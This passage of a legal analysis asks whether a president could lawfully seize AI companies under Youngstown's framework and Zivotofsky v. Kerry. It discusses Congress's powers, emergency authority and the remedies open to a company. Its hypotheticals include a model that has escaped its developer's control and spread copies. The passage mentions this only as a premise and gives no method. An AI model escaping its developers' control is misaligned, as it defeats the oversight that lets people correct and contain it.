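The company could answer with Jackson's example of the Third Amendment. Even in wartime, the government may lodge soldiers in a private house only as a law prescribes, so military need does not by itself allow the president to take over private property. The company could also cite the statute that lets the government take plants when war is imminent. Like the draft law, it applies only after the government places an order. If the government wants the model as a military supply, the statute is strong evidence that Congress has covered the situation, and bypassing it could put the president in the third category. The statute fits less well if officials have to run the company's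 own systems to stop the attack.

Placing this seizure in the second category is therefore tentative, more so than for the escaped model. But the president's chances of winning are better here, because both Frankfurter and Burton left open the possibility that a president could act in such a case. He would lose most of that advantage if the attack turned out to be only a vague possibility, or if he rewrote his order on the thirtieth day to keep the company. Vinson assumed that courts may examine the basis for a president's finding of an emergency, and *Russell* required proof of the emergency.

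### What the third category leaves a president

The president who seized a company over contract terms and the one who ignored a shutdown law would both be in the third category. Either action could be lawful only if it rested on a power that belongs to the president alone and that Congress cannot control.

Jackson's example of such a power was the power to remove officials of executive agencies. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about a child's passport, the Supreme Court ruled for a president in the third category.

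Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem in 2002 to American parents. That year Congress passed a law letting Americans born in the city have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth. Presidents since Truman had declined to recognize any country's sovereignty over Jerusalem, so the State Department recorded only "Jerusalem." When Zivotofsky's mother asked officials to add "Israel," they refused, and his parents sued. The government admitted that it was defying a statute and that the president's power was therefore at its lowest ebb.

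Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, held that the president alone may recognize foreign states, and that Congress had tried to make him contradict himself in an official document. He gave several reasons:

- The Constitution has the president receive ambassadors, which in the 1780s people understood as a way of recognizing the country that sent them. The president also negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, whereas Congress has no means of opening relations with another country by itself.
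- Other governments need one clear answer about whether the United States recognizes them, and Congress cannot always speak with a single voice.
- Presidents have claimed the power since 1793, when Washington's administration received the ambassador of revolutionary France without consulting Congress. For the most part, Congress has gone along.

Hardly any of this applies to an American company. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, supply the armed forces and spend money, and Black thought its power to authorize the taking of private property was beyond question. Foreign governments do not need the president to tell them who runs an AI company. The history also supports Congress's power, since Congress has been writing rules about seizure for more than a century.

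A government lawyer might answer that the rivalry with China has made AI a matter of foreign policy. The secretary of state made a similar argument in 2015, claiming the bulk of foreign affairs powers for the president, but the Court declined to accept so broad a claim. Kennedy wrote that Congress makes the law in foreign as well as domestic matters, and that even after a president recognizes a country, Congress can impose an embargo on it or refuse to confirm an ambassador.

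The decision may still encourage presidents. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in his dissent, excerpted by the National Constitution Center, that the Court had never before accepted a president's "direct defiance of an Act of Congress" in foreign affairs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court's reasoning could give the executive branch an advantage in later foreign affairs disputes with Congress. A scholarly comment, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power*, is more cautious and says the effect of the decision's wider signals will depend on later practice. None of this would help a president much in seizing domestic property. The nearest thing to an exclusive power in a seizure case is command of the armed forces, which Jackson agreed Congress cannot take away. That power would probably let a president send troops to defend a data center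 against foreign attackers, but it would not let him run the company that owns it.

### Whether the second category would save the seizure

A president in the second category is not in conflict with Congress, but he still needs a power of his own. Under Black's opinion, he would almost certainly lack one. Black reasoned that taking possession of private businesses to carry out a new policy is lawmaking, which the Constitution gives to Congress "in both good and bad times". On that view, Congress's silence does not help the president, and the seizure after the escape and the one before the attack are as unlawful as the other two.

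It is uncertain how much of Black's rule survives. Justia doubts that his opinion lays down a constitutional rule, because four of the six justices in the majority cared more that Congress had considered seizure and refused it. The justices in 1952 also disagreed about whether a president could act without Congress. Black and Douglas would have required an act of Congress. Clark and the three dissenters accepted that a president may sometimes act in a grave emergency when Congress has not. Frankfurter and Burton left the matter open. Jackson allowed that such acts might succeed in practice, but he rejected nearly every source of power that Truman's lawyers offered.

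Jackson's objections to those sources do not depend on the category. The lawyers argued that the clause vesting "the executive Power" in the president grants every executive power a government can have. Jackson asked why the framers would then have bothered to list trifling powers, such as asking department heads for written opinions. The lawyers also cited the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Jackson set that duty against the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law.

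Vinson built his dissent on the duty to execute the laws. Since the start of the Korean War, Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid and set up a program to control prices. He saw the seizure as a way to keep these programs from collapsing until Congress could act. A president trying to contain an escaped model would have trouble making the same argument, because Congress has enacted no comparable program for AI. Congress's silence keeps him out of the third category, but it also leaves him with little law to execute. A president facing an imminent attack is better placed, since he can cite all the laws that provide for national defense.

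Long practice is another possible source of presidential power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026) traces the legal defense of the operation against Venezuela's president to Frankfurter's idea that settled practice can add a "gloss" to the Constitution. Vinson cited at least 125 incidents in which presidents had used force abroad without Congress. Presidents have no such record of seizing companies at home, so neither the gloss nor *Dames & Moore* would help them much.

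If the president relied instead on a vague statute such as Title I, the emergency might not help him either. In the 2026 tariff case, three Supreme Court justices wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to the major questions doctrine, so they would still want clear authorization from Congress.

The president who faces an attack therefore has a real chance in the second category, especially if he seizes as little as he can. The president who takes over the developer of an escaped model would probably lose if the company could deal with the copies itself. His case would improve if the company couldn't, or if it refused to try.

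The category may also affect what a court does about an unlawful seizure. In 1952 the government argued that the public interest weighed against an injunction even if the seizure was illegal. Frankfurter refused to weigh the interests himself because Congress had already weighed them in 1947. Where Congress has said nothing, a judge would be freer to leave the government in possession until the danger passed.

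However, Black thought that the harm to a running business would be hard to measure in money, and he noted doubts about whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. An AI company could add that no payment would bring back researchers who had quit. But the company would need an injunction quickly. The Court ruled 55 days after Truman signed his order, and a thirty-day seizure would have ended by then.
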